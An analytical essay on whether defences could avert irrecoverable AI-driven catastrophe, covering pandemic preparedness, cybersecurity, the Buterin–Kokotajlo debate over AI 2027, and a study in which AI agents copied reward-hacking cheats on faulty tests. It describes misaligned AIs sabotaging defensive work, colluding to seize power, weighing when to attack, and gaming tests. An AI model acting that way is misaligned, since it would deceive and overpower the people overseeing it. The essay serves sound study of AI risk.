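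Aircraft wastewater could reveal an outbreak earlier, because travellers carry new diseases between continents. McLaren (2026) explains in *New preprint* that detection can depend less on whose waste scientists sample than on how much other microbes obscure the viruses in it. In early results, human viruses made up a much larger share of the genetic material in aircraft waste than in city sewage. That would make each aircraft sample more informative, but the team needs to sample more aircraft to confirm the result.

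### Respirators, cost and time

A well-fitting respirator protects its wearer within two metres of an infected person, where room filters help least. It also works against unidentified pathogens. This makes respirators especially useful for the people who run hospitals, power stations, water systems and food deliveries.

Countries can easily store too few respirators. In March 2020, US health officials estimated that a severe pandemic would require 3.5 billion disposable N95s in a year. The national stockpile held about 35 million, or 1 per cent of that. Governments bought many more during the pandemic, but disposable respirators expire, and giving 10 million essential workers one a day takes 300 million a month. Reusable respirators with replaceable filters make supplying these workers much easier. At an assumed £25 each, 10 million would cost £250 million, excluding spare filters.

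Cleaning the air everywhere would cost far more. Hay and colleagues estimate that a portable filter costs about £240, plus £27 a year for electricity and £62 a year for replacement parts. Fifteen filters in each of England's 15,000 care homes would cost about £154 million over five years. At the same prices, one filter for each of the roughly 58 million people in England would cost about £40 billion over the same period. Bulk buying would lower the price, but most people spend time in more than one room.

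Portable filters need only a socket, so factory output would probably limit how fast they could be deployed. Fixed lamps also need installers. The French trial used about 70 devices per home, and at that rate England's care homes would need roughly a million. If one team could fit ten a day, a thousand teams would need about five months to equip the care homes, before starting on schools, offices, trains or flats.

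Buterin agrees that some of his measures may be technically possible but unrealistic to deploy quickly in today's world. He replies that the *AI 2027* scenario already assumes extraordinary technology. If the strongest AI can cover fields and forests with factories by 2030, he argues, the second strongest can install some sensors, lamps and filters by then. This is a good reply to that scenario, but it is much less reassuring if AI can help design a pathogen before it can help refit buildings. Attackers might then have a new weapon while defenders still depended on ordinary factories and electricians.

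### Mirror life

Buterin says his biological arguments do not cover mirror life, such as the mirror bacteria that worry Nielsen. He thinks mirror life could not produce the sudden, complete victory in the scenario, and that it is easier to see how people might defend against it, though he does not explain how they would.

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that mirror bacteria could escape many of the immune defences of people, animals and plants, and recommended that nobody create such bacteria. They thought creating them would take at least a decade, though AI might shorten that.

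The reproduction number is of little use for mirror bacteria because it measures spread from person to person. Mirror bacteria might live in soil and water and infect many species, so people could catch them without meeting an infected person. Testing and quarantine would then achieve little. Filters and ultraviolet light should still work on mirror bacteria in the air, since neither relies on an immune system recognizing them, but people cannot keep all their crops and livestock in filtered buildings.

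A slow disaster would leave more time to respond, as Buterin implies, but it could still be irrecoverable. If mirror bacteria became established in the environment, people might understand exactly what was happening and still be unable to remove them, so the best protection is never to make them.

### Which catastrophes become survivable

Humanity could recover from most engineered pandemics even without these defences. The defences make an irrecoverable failure survivable only if a disease would otherwise be deadly and widespread enough to end humanity or cause a permanent collapse.

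These defences have the best chance against a disease about as contagious as early Covid but far deadlier. Today they probably would not stop it, since surveillance covers little of the population and few buildings have strong air cleaning. A wealthy country that started now could plausibly have reusable respirators for its essential workers and sequencing results within three to five days by about 2030. Both use existing technology and require no rebuilding. Together they could keep food, water and power going while scientists developed vaccines, even if the disease kept spreading among everyone else. Poorer countries would probably need help to do the same.

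Stopping a disease as contagious as measles would require nearly every measure in Buterin's estimate to work nearly everywhere. On current evidence, that is unlikely before the late 2030s unless AI greatly speeds up construction or the far-UVC trials show a very large effect. Until then, survival would depend on respirators and on communities that could isolate themselves for a long time.

If an attacker releases a pathogen in many places at once, the outcome depends mainly on how many people it infects before anyone notices. Respirators could protect those not yet infected, and clean air would slow further spread. If the attack missed only a few scattered groups, even stopping all further transmission would come too late to save most people and would not guarantee that the survivors could rebuild.

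## Defence of computer systems

Computers should be easier to harden than buildings, because a software developer can repair a flaw once and send the fix to every user, while clean air requires equipment in every building. Buterin, Narayanan and Kapoor also expect AI to help defenders more than attackers. If they are right, premise 4 is much weaker for any catastrophe that begins with hacking.

### Why defenders might win

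In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin claims that the "endgame" of cybersecurity strongly favours defence, whereas many security professionals think the best anyone can do is fix flaws quickly and deter attackers by being able to hack them back. A program contains a finite number of flaws, and its developer can search for them before anyone else has a copy. If good bug-finding AI is openly available, Buterin expects developers to run it on every new version and remove the flaws before release. He also cites a long decline in bugs per thousand lines of carefully written code, though his figures come from an AI-generated survey.

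Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar argument in their original Knight First Amendment Institute essay. Their example is fuzzing, which feeds a program huge numbers of unusual inputs to see whether any make it fail. Google added language models to the fuzzing tools it uses on open-source software and found potential security flaws more effectively than before. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that making models useless for finding bugs would mainly hurt defenders, because determined attackers could train their own.

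Defenders benefit most from searching for flaws first when their tools are as good as attackers' tools. Suppose a program has 100 serious flaws, and its developer uses a tool to find 90 of them, then fixes those before release. An attacker whose tool finds only the same 90 has nothing left to exploit. But if the attacker's tool can find eight more, those eight are still available, and one may be enough for a successful attack. Buterin accepts that if an attacker alone had a superintelligent bug finder, they would find many flaws in the short term.

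Buterin expects two kinds of flaw to survive even in the long run. The first arises because human intentions are complicated. A bank's software might work exactly as its designers specified and still let a carer withdraw a customer's savings against the customer's wishes. The second occurs in software that is not critical to security, where companies will probably use cheaper programming to add features instead of removing bugs. He thinks neither kind would let an attacker take control of "the thing keeping us alive".

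That is too confident about complicated intentions. The rules for who may override a power station's safety system in an emergency are also hard to specify, and a mistake in them could be very dangerous.

### What a proof can guarantee

Buterin's optimism relies partly on formal verification, which can prove that a program meets its specification for all possible inputs at once. Testing can rarely do this. A program that takes a single 64-bit number has about 18 quintillion possible inputs, and checking a billion of them every second would take 585 years.

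Formal verification has remained rare because it takes so much labour. In 2009 researchers in Australia completed a proof for seL4, the kernel, or core, of an operating system. The proof took roughly 20 person-years for about 8,700 lines of code. At the same rate, verifying the Linux kernel, which has around 40 million lines, would take about 90,000 person-years.

AI could make such proofs much easier to produce, since it has recently produced many mathematical results that a computer can check. However, the cryptographer Matthew Green warns in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) that these proofs depend heavily on how the theorem is stated, and that human experts often have to check the statement. Green was discussing proofs about attacks on encryption, but the same is true of proofs about software. For example, a proof that a valve opens only for someone with the right password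 does not guarantee that everyone with the password is supposed to have it.

A proof about software also assumes that the computer running it works as described. Buterin therefore wants manufacturers to verify critical hardware as they make it.

As with biological defence, Buterin answers people who doubt that code can be free of security flaws by pointing to what *AI 2027* assumes, which is 100 million superintelligent AI copies thinking at 2,400 times human speed. If they could not write such code, he argues, superintelligence would be far less powerful than *AI 2027* claims. But secure software, like air filters, helps only if people install it before an attack.

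### Flaws found and fixed in 2026

Richard Horne, who runs Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said in 2026 that AI was enabling people to find and fix software flaws faster than ever (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). According to Horne, the Linux kernel project fixed more than 1,000 vulnerabilities in October alone, and major technology companies were fixing hundreds in a single update. The British government also planned a four-week pilot using AI to search its own networks, then extended the project to live systems, where it found hundreds of potential problems, some of them critical.

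These numbers support Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that AI is useful for defence, but they do not measure how many of the flaws an attacker could have used, or how many remain. If developers are fixing a finite stock of old flaws, equally thorough searches should eventually find fewer. A thousand fixes in one month could mean that the stock is shrinking quickly, or that it was far larger than anyone thought.

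A fix also protects only the people who install it. According to the NCSC, even hackers linked to governments often exploit flaws for which the victim has not installed an available fix. Microsoft released a fix in March 2017 for the flaw that the WannaCry attack used, but two months later the attack still infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. Some organizations run products so old that the makers no longer issue fixes for them.

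The NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, wrote in 2025 that people know how to build secure products but have too little commercial incentive to do so. Britain now plans to consult on making technology companies liable for breaches caused by insecure products. Buterin's argument is mainly about what developers will be able to do, but better tools alone will not make companies pay for security or replace old equipment.

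### Attacks since September

Defenders seemed to be ahead for most of 2026. In *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, Martin (2026) reported in September that software makers had issued fixes at record rates, while nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks.

*UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that on 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had observed "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers were combining software built for authorized security testing with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models. This made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but they exploited no new weaknesses. The NCSC said that good security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen.

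This is encouraging for supporters of hardening, because it suggests that known defences still work when people use them. But the NCSC can judge only the attacks that somebody has noticed, so its evidence would miss a skilled attacker who stayed hidden. The NCSC describes the current tools as noisy and easy to detect, and warns that later ones may be quieter.

Some of the clearest numbers on unauthorized access come from Japan, where companies must report leaks of personal data to a national commission within days of discovering them. According to *Double Trouble* (Nippon.com Staff, 2026), the commission received fewer than 200 reports of unauthorized access a month from April to June, and 830 in the first 16 days of October. Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) gives 303 for September. The daily rate rose about fivefold, from 10 in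 September to 52 in early October.

The number of attacks may have risen less than the number of reports, because when hackers break into one cloud provider, many of its customers may each have to report it. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI, but the commission's figures do not separate them from the rest. Even so, a fivefold increase within weeks leaves organizations very little time to adapt. The Japanese government promised emergency measures at the end of October.

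On 5 December the FBI warned in *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) of AI-enabled campaigns against critical infrastructure around the world since at least October. "Super intelligence" in the title means artificial intelligence. Skinner (2026), in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, explains that an executive order directs agencies to replace the usual term with the new one. The US cybersecurity agency CISA also reported "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools that week. These warnings do not give figures for successful and failed attempts, so they do not show whether attackers or defenders are winning.

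### New tools and old systems

Developers might eventually remove nearly all serious flaws before release, which would give defenders a long-run advantage. But several very bad years could come first, because during the transition attackers already have AI, while most organizations still use software written without it.

Attackers can also use AI more freely than defenders. Dave Chismon, another senior NCSC official, points out that an attack has a clear measure of success, which suits automated tools, whereas it is often hard to tell whether a defensive step has worked. An attacker loses little when an attack fails, but a defender's mistake can shut down the system being protected. Chismon therefore thinks that a person has to weigh each defensive action, and that automated defence cannot yet be relied on.

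The FBI nonetheless recommends that organizations automate basic containment, such as isolating an infected computer, because people react too slowly. The two positions are easier to reconcile for actions that people can quickly undo. Isolating one office computer for an hour does little harm if the alarm was false, but disconnecting a hospital's systems might endanger patients.

A simple calculation illustrates how faster attacks change the risk. Suppose half of the computers that still need a fix receive it in each fixed period. The table gives the share still unprotected when attackers begin to exploit the flaw:

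| Time for half the remaining computers to get the fix | Attack begins after 60 days | After 14 days | After 2 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 25% | 72% | 95% |
| 7 days | Under 1% | 25% | 82% |
| 1 day | Almost none | Almost none | 25% |

If attackers become 30 times faster, defenders must install fixes 30 times faster to stay as safe as before. Computers that never receive fixes remain exposed, however quickly defenders fix the others.

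Officials and companies agree that time is short. In an August letter, more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, warned of a "limited window" to strengthen defences, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). They also said that AI was helping defenders fix weaknesses that had built up over years, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026).

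The time defenders have to respond seemed to shrink further on 1 December. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that two AI models had solved the UK AI Security Institute's hardest hacking test, even though the testers had not planted a flaw for them to find. The NCSC advised organizations to expose fewer systems to the internet and install fixes within hours.

The NCSC still believes that the "structural advantage will remain with defenders", because they own their systems and can monitor and change them, but it says they will have to invest to realize this advantage. The transition could also repeat, because each new generation of AI may find flaws that the last one missed, and defenders would have to search and repair everything again. If new generations arrive faster than organizations can install fixes, the long run that Buterin describes may never begin. Giving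 defenders each new model first would help if they had enough time to fix the flaws it found before attackers got something similar.

### A weakness in shared mathematics

On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had discovered flaws in certain cryptographic methods on which the internet relies. These weaknesses lie in the mathematics behind the methods, not in any particular program, and have always existed. The companies said there was no immediate threat to the public, and they did not name the affected methods or publish how they had found the weaknesses.

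The US government had already mentioned the discoveries in two notices on 2 December. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) reports that three agencies found no immediate and widespread threat, while the National Security Agency (NSA), in its own notice, called the discoveries "a significant threat". Both could be true if the weaknesses are serious but hard to exploit today. Outsiders cannot check this because the companies have restricted access to the findings.

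Formal verification of software would not have caught these weaknesses, because a program can carry out an encryption method perfectly and still be insecure if the method itself is weak. Buterin's list of two kinds of surviving flaw is therefore incomplete. It does not cover this case, in which the designers' intention was clear and the software is critical to security.

A shared weakness is also harder to repair. A browser maker can fix its own code and send out an update, but replacing an encryption method means changing browsers, servers, phones and many other products. Both ends of a connection have to support the new method. New encryption also cannot protect old messages that somebody has already copied.

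Systems that rely on the same component are much more likely to fail at the same time. If ten systems each had an independent 5 per cent chance of failing in a given month, the chance of all ten failing that month would be about one in ten trillion. If all ten relied on one component with a 1 per cent chance of failing that month, the chance would be at least 1 per cent.

In this case a replacement already exists. The weaknesses do not affect the US government's standards for post-quantum cryptography, which relies on different mathematics and is designed to resist future quantum computers. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to move their systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027, instead of several years later. Many organizations with less money and expertise will probably take longer.

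AI can also test new cryptographic methods before people depend on them. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a proposed post-quantum method for digital signatures. The attack did not affect any system in use. Willison (2026) quotes Green, who thought there could be no better time for AI to become good at this work, unless it undermines all the hard mathematical problems on which such methods rely. Green's reason was that the world was already choosing replacements.

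As far as outsiders can tell, the December discoveries are a success for the strategy of searching first. But two companies made such discoveries within months, which suggests that others could too. The companies cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from finding the same things.

### Which cyber failures could be irrecoverable

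Most cyberattacks leave people able to respond, even when part of the damage is permanent. A hospital cannot make stolen medical records secret again, but it can treat patients and improve its security. Even if all the encryption that protects the internet failed, people could still correct the problem. They could deliver secret keys by hand and go back to paper for some purposes, though this would be enormously expensive.

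The theft of a powerful AI model's weights may be irreversible, because nobody can recall every copy. But it leads to an irrecoverable failure only if the model can do something that people cannot survive or undo.

Hacking is most dangerous when it starts another kind of catastrophe or removes the means of repair. An attacker might gain control of weapons or of a laboratory that can make pathogens, or might capture the systems that people use to distribute software updates, restore backups and communicate, and then block every attempt at correction. The faulty update to the Viking 1 lander blocked correction by accident. An AI attacker could also use captured computers to keep itself running.

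The systems that matter most for irrecoverable failure are therefore a small part of the world's software. Suppose there were 50 of them, each with 100,000 lines of essential code. At the effort per line that seL4 required, verifying them all would take about 11,500 person-years. At £150,000 per person-year, the cost would be about £1.7 billion, which governments could afford even if AI did not lower it. Some protections are cheaper, such as keeping tested backups offline and ensuring that operators can run a water system by hand.

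Choosing the right 50 systems would be difficult, because an obscure component may turn out to support many others. Defenders would also need to trust any AI they used to write or check the code. But securing them is much more achievable than securing every computer, and ordinary companies could still suffer breaches without threatening humanity's ability to recover.

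## Whether defences hold when the strongest AI is the attacker

Securing the world's most important computer systems is realistic if defenders can trust the AI they use and their tools are about as good as the attacker's. Neither would be true if the attacker were the most capable AI in the world and its developer already trusted it. Premise 4, that defences built in advance would not reliably hold, is most plausible in this situation.

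### Enormous powers on one side

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) describes such an attack in detail. The scenario has two endings. In the fatal one, a fictional American company, OpenBrain, keeps using an AI that shows signs of working against it, because a Chinese rival is only two months behind. The AI builds its own goals into the successor it designs. Officials find the successor's advice so useful that they let it run much of the economy and the armed forces. The leading Chinese AI is also misaligned, and the two AIs secretly agree to replace themselves with a joint system, Consensus-1, under cover of a peace treaty. In mid-2030 Consensus-1 kills almost everyone with engineered diseases, and drones kill the survivors.

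Buterin's main objection in *My response to AI 2027* is that the scenario gives one side enormous powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly where they were. *AI 2027* predicts cures for cancer and even ageing by 2029, including in its fatal ending. Buterin finds it implausible that people with such medicine would lack defences such as a wearable device that makes and injects treatments for new infections. He asks what would happen if both sides had powerful AI.

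In his July 2025 comments on LessWrong, Kokotajlo saw no contradiction in misaligned AIs curing cancer but not building a defence against themselves. He imagined that by 2028 the leading companies would have bought, partnered with or crushed their competitors, so nearly all new technology would come from those AIs.

The scenario's timing creates a further problem for Buterin. His argument about disease concerns the attack in 2030, but *AI 2027* says that December 2027 was probably the last month in which people had any plausible chance of controlling their future. Better air filters and medicine might have prevented extinction in 2030, but people would still have lived under AI systems they could not remove. To prevent an irrecoverable failure, defences would have to work earlier, while the AI was still gaining influence.

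### Three preconditions for defence

Buterin accepts that his defences would protect more than a few enthusiasts only under three conditions:

1. Local authorities, whether human or AI, run physical security, and the leading AI does not control them all.
2. The leading AI cannot hack everyone's defences and disable them immediately.
3. The leading AI does not dominate the information people receive so completely that nobody wants to build defences.

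He thinks security may or may not end up under local control, because governments might all depend on one supplier or choose a mix of local and open-source technology. His argument that hackers can be resisted depends on his expectation that secure software will eventually favour defenders.

Kokotajlo agreed that these conditions might prevent a single blow from destroying everyone's defences, but did not agree that they would prevent defeat in a war. France could make its power grid impossible to hack and still lose to an army of robots built in American and Chinese factories. Another researcher, Lukas Finnveden, pointed out that local control of security is meant to deal with this, because no single AI would then command even the American armed forces. Finnveden doubted that police forces could match a national army, but thought the government might want several companies to supply its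 military AI.

Kokotajlo expects the government to reject such an arrangement because it would slow the race with China and because officials would already have decided that OpenBrain's AI was trustworthy. This is a political prediction, and governments could still prove it wrong by deciding now that no single company's AI may run all their forces.

### Resisting persuasion

To protect people against mass persuasion, Buterin wants them to get information from many separate sources, so that no single system can shape what everyone believes. He also wants each person to have an AI that runs on their own device and acts in their interest. An early example is the Taiwanese app Message Checker, which examines messages on the user's phone. With such an AI, a person facing a superintelligent persuader would have help from a system only slightly less capable than the persuader.

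Buterin concedes that getting such tools to everybody quickly would be very hard. It might be enough to start with the people who make the most important decisions, such as politicians, civil servants and programmers at some companies. In his experience, many of them are already comfortable consulting several AIs.

Kokotajlo asks where the loyal AI would come from. In the fatal ending, nobody learns in time how to make a highly capable AI loyal to anyone. The Chinese company's AI might be capable enough to help, but it is also misaligned, and American leaders would have no reason to trust it. A much weaker AI could still catch simple falsehoods, but it would not be the nearly equal adviser that Buterin has in mind.

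A tool for detecting manipulation might also look for the wrong thing. *AI 2027* deliberately avoids assuming that an AI could talk anyone into anything, and says its plot would make sense even if the AI were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist. The AI gains power largely by giving excellent advice and supporting what many leaders already believe, that it is safe. An app that flags false claims would find little wrong with a good economic plan. Limiting how much authority any AI can have, however well it has performed, would address this danger more directly.

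### Deterring an attack that might fail

Buterin thinks defences could be valuable even if they only made an attack likely to partly fail, because an AI that already held a powerful position might then decide not to risk attacking.

Whether defences deter an AI from attacking depends on what it would lose if it failed. Suppose complete control of the world is worth 100 to it and a failed attack leaves it with nothing. If its present position is worth 80, attacking makes sense only when the chance of success is above 80 per cent. If people are about to shut it down and its position is worth only 5, a chance above 5 per cent is enough. Defences that cut the chance of success from 95 to 60 per cent would therefore deter the AI in the first case but not in the second.

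Even a comfortable AI might only postpone an attack rather than give it up. Consensus-1 delays its attack for unusually long because gathering more power makes success more certain. Partial defences could cause the same delay, but the delay would help people only if they strengthened their defences faster than the AI could weaken them. Deterrence also doesn't return control to people who have already lost it.

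### Who would build the defences

Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, raised a more basic objection in the LessWrong exchange. AI would produce Buterin's defences, and in the scenario all the best AIs belong to one coalition. Those AIs could fail to produce any defence that threatened their plans, or produce a poor version of it. Demski also thinks a superintelligence would probably find a better method of attack than any that people can describe in advance.

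The point about unknown methods is hard to test, because it would count equally against any proposed defence. The point about who designs the defences is more specific and more damaging, because even an excellent air filter factory is little help if the attacker wrote the filters' specifications.

Tom Davidson, who studies how advanced AI might lead to a takeover, replied that withholding good work would be risky for the AI. A company could ask its AI for the 50 most promising defensive projects and ask human experts for their own list. If the experts had an excellent idea that the AI had missed, this would be some evidence of sabotage, and the company could retrain the AI. Davidson admitted that a company probably would not go to this much effort, and that it was unclear how much it would help.

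Kokotajlo doubts that people would agree on what the evidence meant. He compares the problem to judging OpenAI. Outside experts could list ten reforms that would stop the company from gaining too much power, and it might not be carrying out any of them. Some people would find this sinister, while others would see an ordinary disagreement about priorities. An AI could likewise support many impressive defensive projects and neglect the few that mattered.

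Finnveden thought this comparison depended on how many people were suspicious. A few nonprofits have little influence over OpenAI, but the US government and most of civil society acting together would have a great deal. If everyone at OpenBrain wanted strong defences and checked the AI's work, they might succeed. Kokotajlo accepted that this would differ from the situation he had been imagining, in which the leaders trusted the AI and only a few employees were worried.

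Davidson's check could therefore be useful, but a company would have to adopt it before becoming confident in its AI. It also requires experts who can still recognize a good idea without the AI's help, which becomes less likely as the AI moves further ahead of them.

### How much a six-month lead matters

Kokotajlo agrees with Buterin that a rival company with a trustworthy AI could prepare countermeasures to a particular attack, such as an engineered disease. But he fears that defenders six months behind would lose, because the stronger AI could undermine their preparations or think of a strategy they had missed. Davidson replies that both a takeover and large-scale defences would need years of physical construction, so a six-month lead should make little difference.

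How much a six-month lead matters depends on how fast AI is improving. METR estimates that Anthropic's recent progress has been twice as fast as before. At that rate, a six-month lead equals a year of progress at the old pace. In the *AI 2027* scenario, OpenBrain makes a year's worth of improvements in AI methods every week in September 2027. If that pace lasted for six months, the lead would equal about 26 years of such improvements, although *AI 2027* predicts that the AI would reach the limits of its current design well before then.

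Davidson's reply also works better against some attacks than others. An AI that needs a robot army has to build factories, which gives defenders time to notice and respond, but an AI that gains power by advising officials can use existing institutions. Defenders' construction is also slow, even when their AI is as good as the attacker's. If refitting buildings takes three years and preparing an attack takes one, the defenders will be too late unless they started at least two years before the attacker.

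Kokotajlo would be more optimistic if several American companies stayed within three months of the leader during rapid AI self-improvement and at least one of them had a trustworthy AI. But he thinks making an AI trustworthy would set a company back by more than three months. If so, the companies close enough to the leader to defend people would tend to be the ones whose AI could not be trusted. This is his strongest argument against relying on competition, though it assumes that the leading companies do not all have to do the same safety work.

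### Whether misaligned AIs would cooperate

Competition between companies might not protect people even if no company had a lead. Finnveden warned that several misaligned superintelligences, with no aligned one to oppose them, could probably cooperate against humanity and divide the gains.

Davidson asked why AIs planning a takeover would not make deals with people instead. A single AI that changed sides could expose all the others. People could also offer rewards through courts and governments that they intended to preserve, whereas the AIs would have reason to doubt each other's promises. Davidson compared the AIs to revolutionaries, who often turn on one another after destroying the rule of law.

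Finnveden supports offering such deals but does not expect them to prevent a takeover reliably. Even if people could avoid one by promising AIs a large share of future resources, he thinks there is a less than 50 per cent chance that they would. Very capable AIs might also make it impossible for people to judge which AIs were telling the truth. Another participant, Thane Ruthenis, argued that people could never enforce a bargain with a superintelligence, which would betray them once it no longer needed them. Davidson conceded that superintelligent AIs would eventually become good at making useful deals, while people might not.

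*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), an AI Futures Project scenario written mainly by Steven Veld, begins with three leading American companies only a month apart in AI development. One of them eventually produces an aligned AI. Two misaligned AIs, one American and one Chinese, join forces because neither can win alone. They put their chance of taking over at only 10 per cent, but they expect to fall behind soon and so have little to lose. They threaten war and get a deal that leaves people the Earth but gives the two AIs three quarters of the rest of the universe.

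The outcome is much better than the fatal ending of *AI 2027*, in large part because of an aligned competitor. But it still includes a permanent loss, which the White House accepts and keeps secret from nearly everyone else. Veld is also more optimistic about alignment than the rest of the project, and Kokotajlo thought the scenario was a little too fast and too optimistic. The scenario shows how closely the result depends on the assumptions, but it doesn't establish which assumptions are correct.

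### Evidence from agents that copy cheating

Current AI systems provide some evidence on whether many of them would fail together. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents, most of them copies of one OpenAI model. Each agent received a programming task with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade writing code just to get past the test and allowed the agent to report the problem instead.

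Seven per cent of the agents working alone cheated. In teams, 94 per cent cheated after seeing that an automatic check had accepted a teammate's cheat, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34 per cent of the agents who then saw them still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others.

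These results support Demski's concern that having many AIs may provide less safety than it seems to. Demski argued that even hundreds of companies would train their AIs with similar methods and data. Ten defensive systems built on the same model could share a weakness, and bad behaviour could spread between them if they read each other's work.

However, the models did not all behave alike. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid notes that another study found an earlier Claude model copying cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, so this may not be a lasting difference between the companies. But Opus 5.5's behaviour does show that a mixture of models can include some that resist copying cheats. Warnings from honest agents also helped, cutting cheating from 64 to 21 per cent in one experiment, but they worked much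 less well once the automatic check had accepted a cheat.

The study provides much less evidence about Finnveden's fear of a coordinated takeover. The agents copied a shortcut that was openly visible in a shared record. They did not have to form a secret plan, bargain over different goals or keep cooperating for months. The cheating also did not always last. All 3,055 agents in the large networks followed the rules when they moved to a second problem.

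### What each side has to assume

Kokotajlo challenged Buterin to write his own version of the scenario, in about five pages, showing how the misaligned AIs fail to take over after winning the trust of business and political leaders. He predicted that Buterin would struggle to explain who builds the loyal AI advisers in time. The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* argues for such exercises because they can expose hidden assumptions, but warns that writing a detailed story can make the writer too confident in it. That is also a reason for caution about *AI 2027*. The Foresight Institute's *Two new AI futures mapped out* includes a d/acc scenario for 2035, with input from Buterin, and offers it as a starting point for criticism rather than a prediction.

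The two sides need different assumptions about three things:

| | Buterin's defences could hold if | Kokotajlo's fears are justified if |
|---|---|---|
| Leading developers | Several remain independent | They merge, or one or two dominate |
| Gap between them | It is small compared with the time an attack takes | Even a few months give the leader a decisive advantage |
| Trustworthy AI | At least one developer near the front has it | No developer near the front has it |

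Having more developers can make people safer if one trustworthy AI is enough to protect everyone, but less safe if one misaligned AI is enough to defeat everyone. Suppose each of five developers independently has a 50 per cent chance of producing a trustworthy AI. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 97 per cent, but the chance that all five succeed is only about 3 per cent. If the developers use such similar methods that they all succeed or fail together, both chances stay at 50 per cent however many developers there are.

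Kokotajlo has moved closer to Buterin on the number of developers. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes his 2026 proposal to let companies in several countries reach comparable capabilities. But he would combine this with a US-China agreement to delay superintelligence until around 2040, so he still does not expect a balance of power to be enough by itself.

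Trustworthiness is the hardest condition to meet, because defenders need to have a trustworthy AI and to know which one it is. Eli Lifland, who also co-wrote *AI 2027*, suggested in the exchange that people's ability to evaluate an AI's alignment could matter more than their ability to build an aligned human-level AI. In Veld's scenario, an aligned AI and a misaligned one test each other for a week, and human scientists find the results ambiguous. The government shuts down the misaligned one, but hackers have already stolen a copy.

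## Using the delay before dangerous capabilities become widely available

Terrorists and criminals rarely have the strongest AI. Many of them will use models that anyone can download, which usually take several months to match the leading ones. Diffusion-based safety relies on people using this delay to build defences. If they finish in time, premise 4 fails for this kind of misuse. Premise 3 is weaker too, because tests of the leading models can reveal the danger before anyone gets hurt.

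### Adaptation buffers

Helen Toner points out that the most advanced AI models keep getting more expensive to train, while the cost of reproducing any given level of performance falls quickly. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster today can often run on a high-end gaming chip a couple of years later. A government can therefore monitor the most advanced systems by watching only a few very large projects, but to stop people from obtaining a fixed capability, such as help with making smallpox, it has to watch more people every year.

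Toner compares this to a world in which building a nuclear weapon takes less and less uranium. Inspectors would start by monitoring enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

Toner therefore accepts that dangerous capabilities will spread, and wants people to use the adaptation buffer to prepare. Governments could help power and water companies improve their security, screen orders for synthetic DNA and stockpile protective equipment. To gain time, Toner suggests that developers hold back open versions of a new capability for a limited period, and that researchers forecast the capability so that defensive work starts sooner.

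### Avoidance, defence and remedy

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* offers a way to decide what to build during the delay. Bernardi and colleagues divide the path to harm into five steps: developers create a capability, it spreads, somebody uses it dangerously, that use causes an initial harm, and the harm has wider effects. Restrictions on AI act on the first two steps. Avoidance acts on the dangerous use, defence acts on the initial harm, and remedy acts on the wider effects.

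Suppose a criminal uses AI to write emails that trick an arms manufacturer's employees into giving away access to secret files. The company could make its employees' contact details harder to find (avoidance). It could train employees to spot such emails and require a colleague's approval before anyone opens the most sensitive files (defence). If it had planted false documents among the real ones, whoever bought the stolen files could not rely on them (remedy).

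Bernardi and colleagues also apply the framework to a society that gradually loses control to AI decision-makers. Regulators could limit automation in high-stakes jobs, and organizations could require human approval and audits. As a remedy, they suggest that government agencies remove harmful AI systems from powerful positions, which would work only if the government still had more power than the systems. By definition, an irrecoverable failure has no remedy, so avoidance and defence have to be ready beforehand.

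To adapt, a society has to identify a risk, choose a response, carry it out and check whether it works. Bernardi and colleagues note that this took decades for smoking, even after people widely understood the harm. They warn that some damage from AI could become permanent if nobody stops it early, and recommend that companies release models in stages to give society more time.

### How far open models trail

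Most estimates of the delay compare closed models, which people can use only through the developer, with open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. Several concern GLM-5.2, which was probably the most capable open-weight model when the Chinese company Z.ai released it in June 2026.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.2's hacking skills for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026). The model did better on short tasks than on a simulated 32-step attack against a company's network, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, assessed the model's general ability as well as its hacking. A third comparison, *How far behind is open-source AI?* by yaroslavvb (2026), uses a commercial index of general ability.

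Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects the group's estimates for several kinds of test. The LessWrong essay *How far behind are open models* separates public tests from private ones, whose questions developers cannot see.

| Estimate | Type of test | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability | About 3 |
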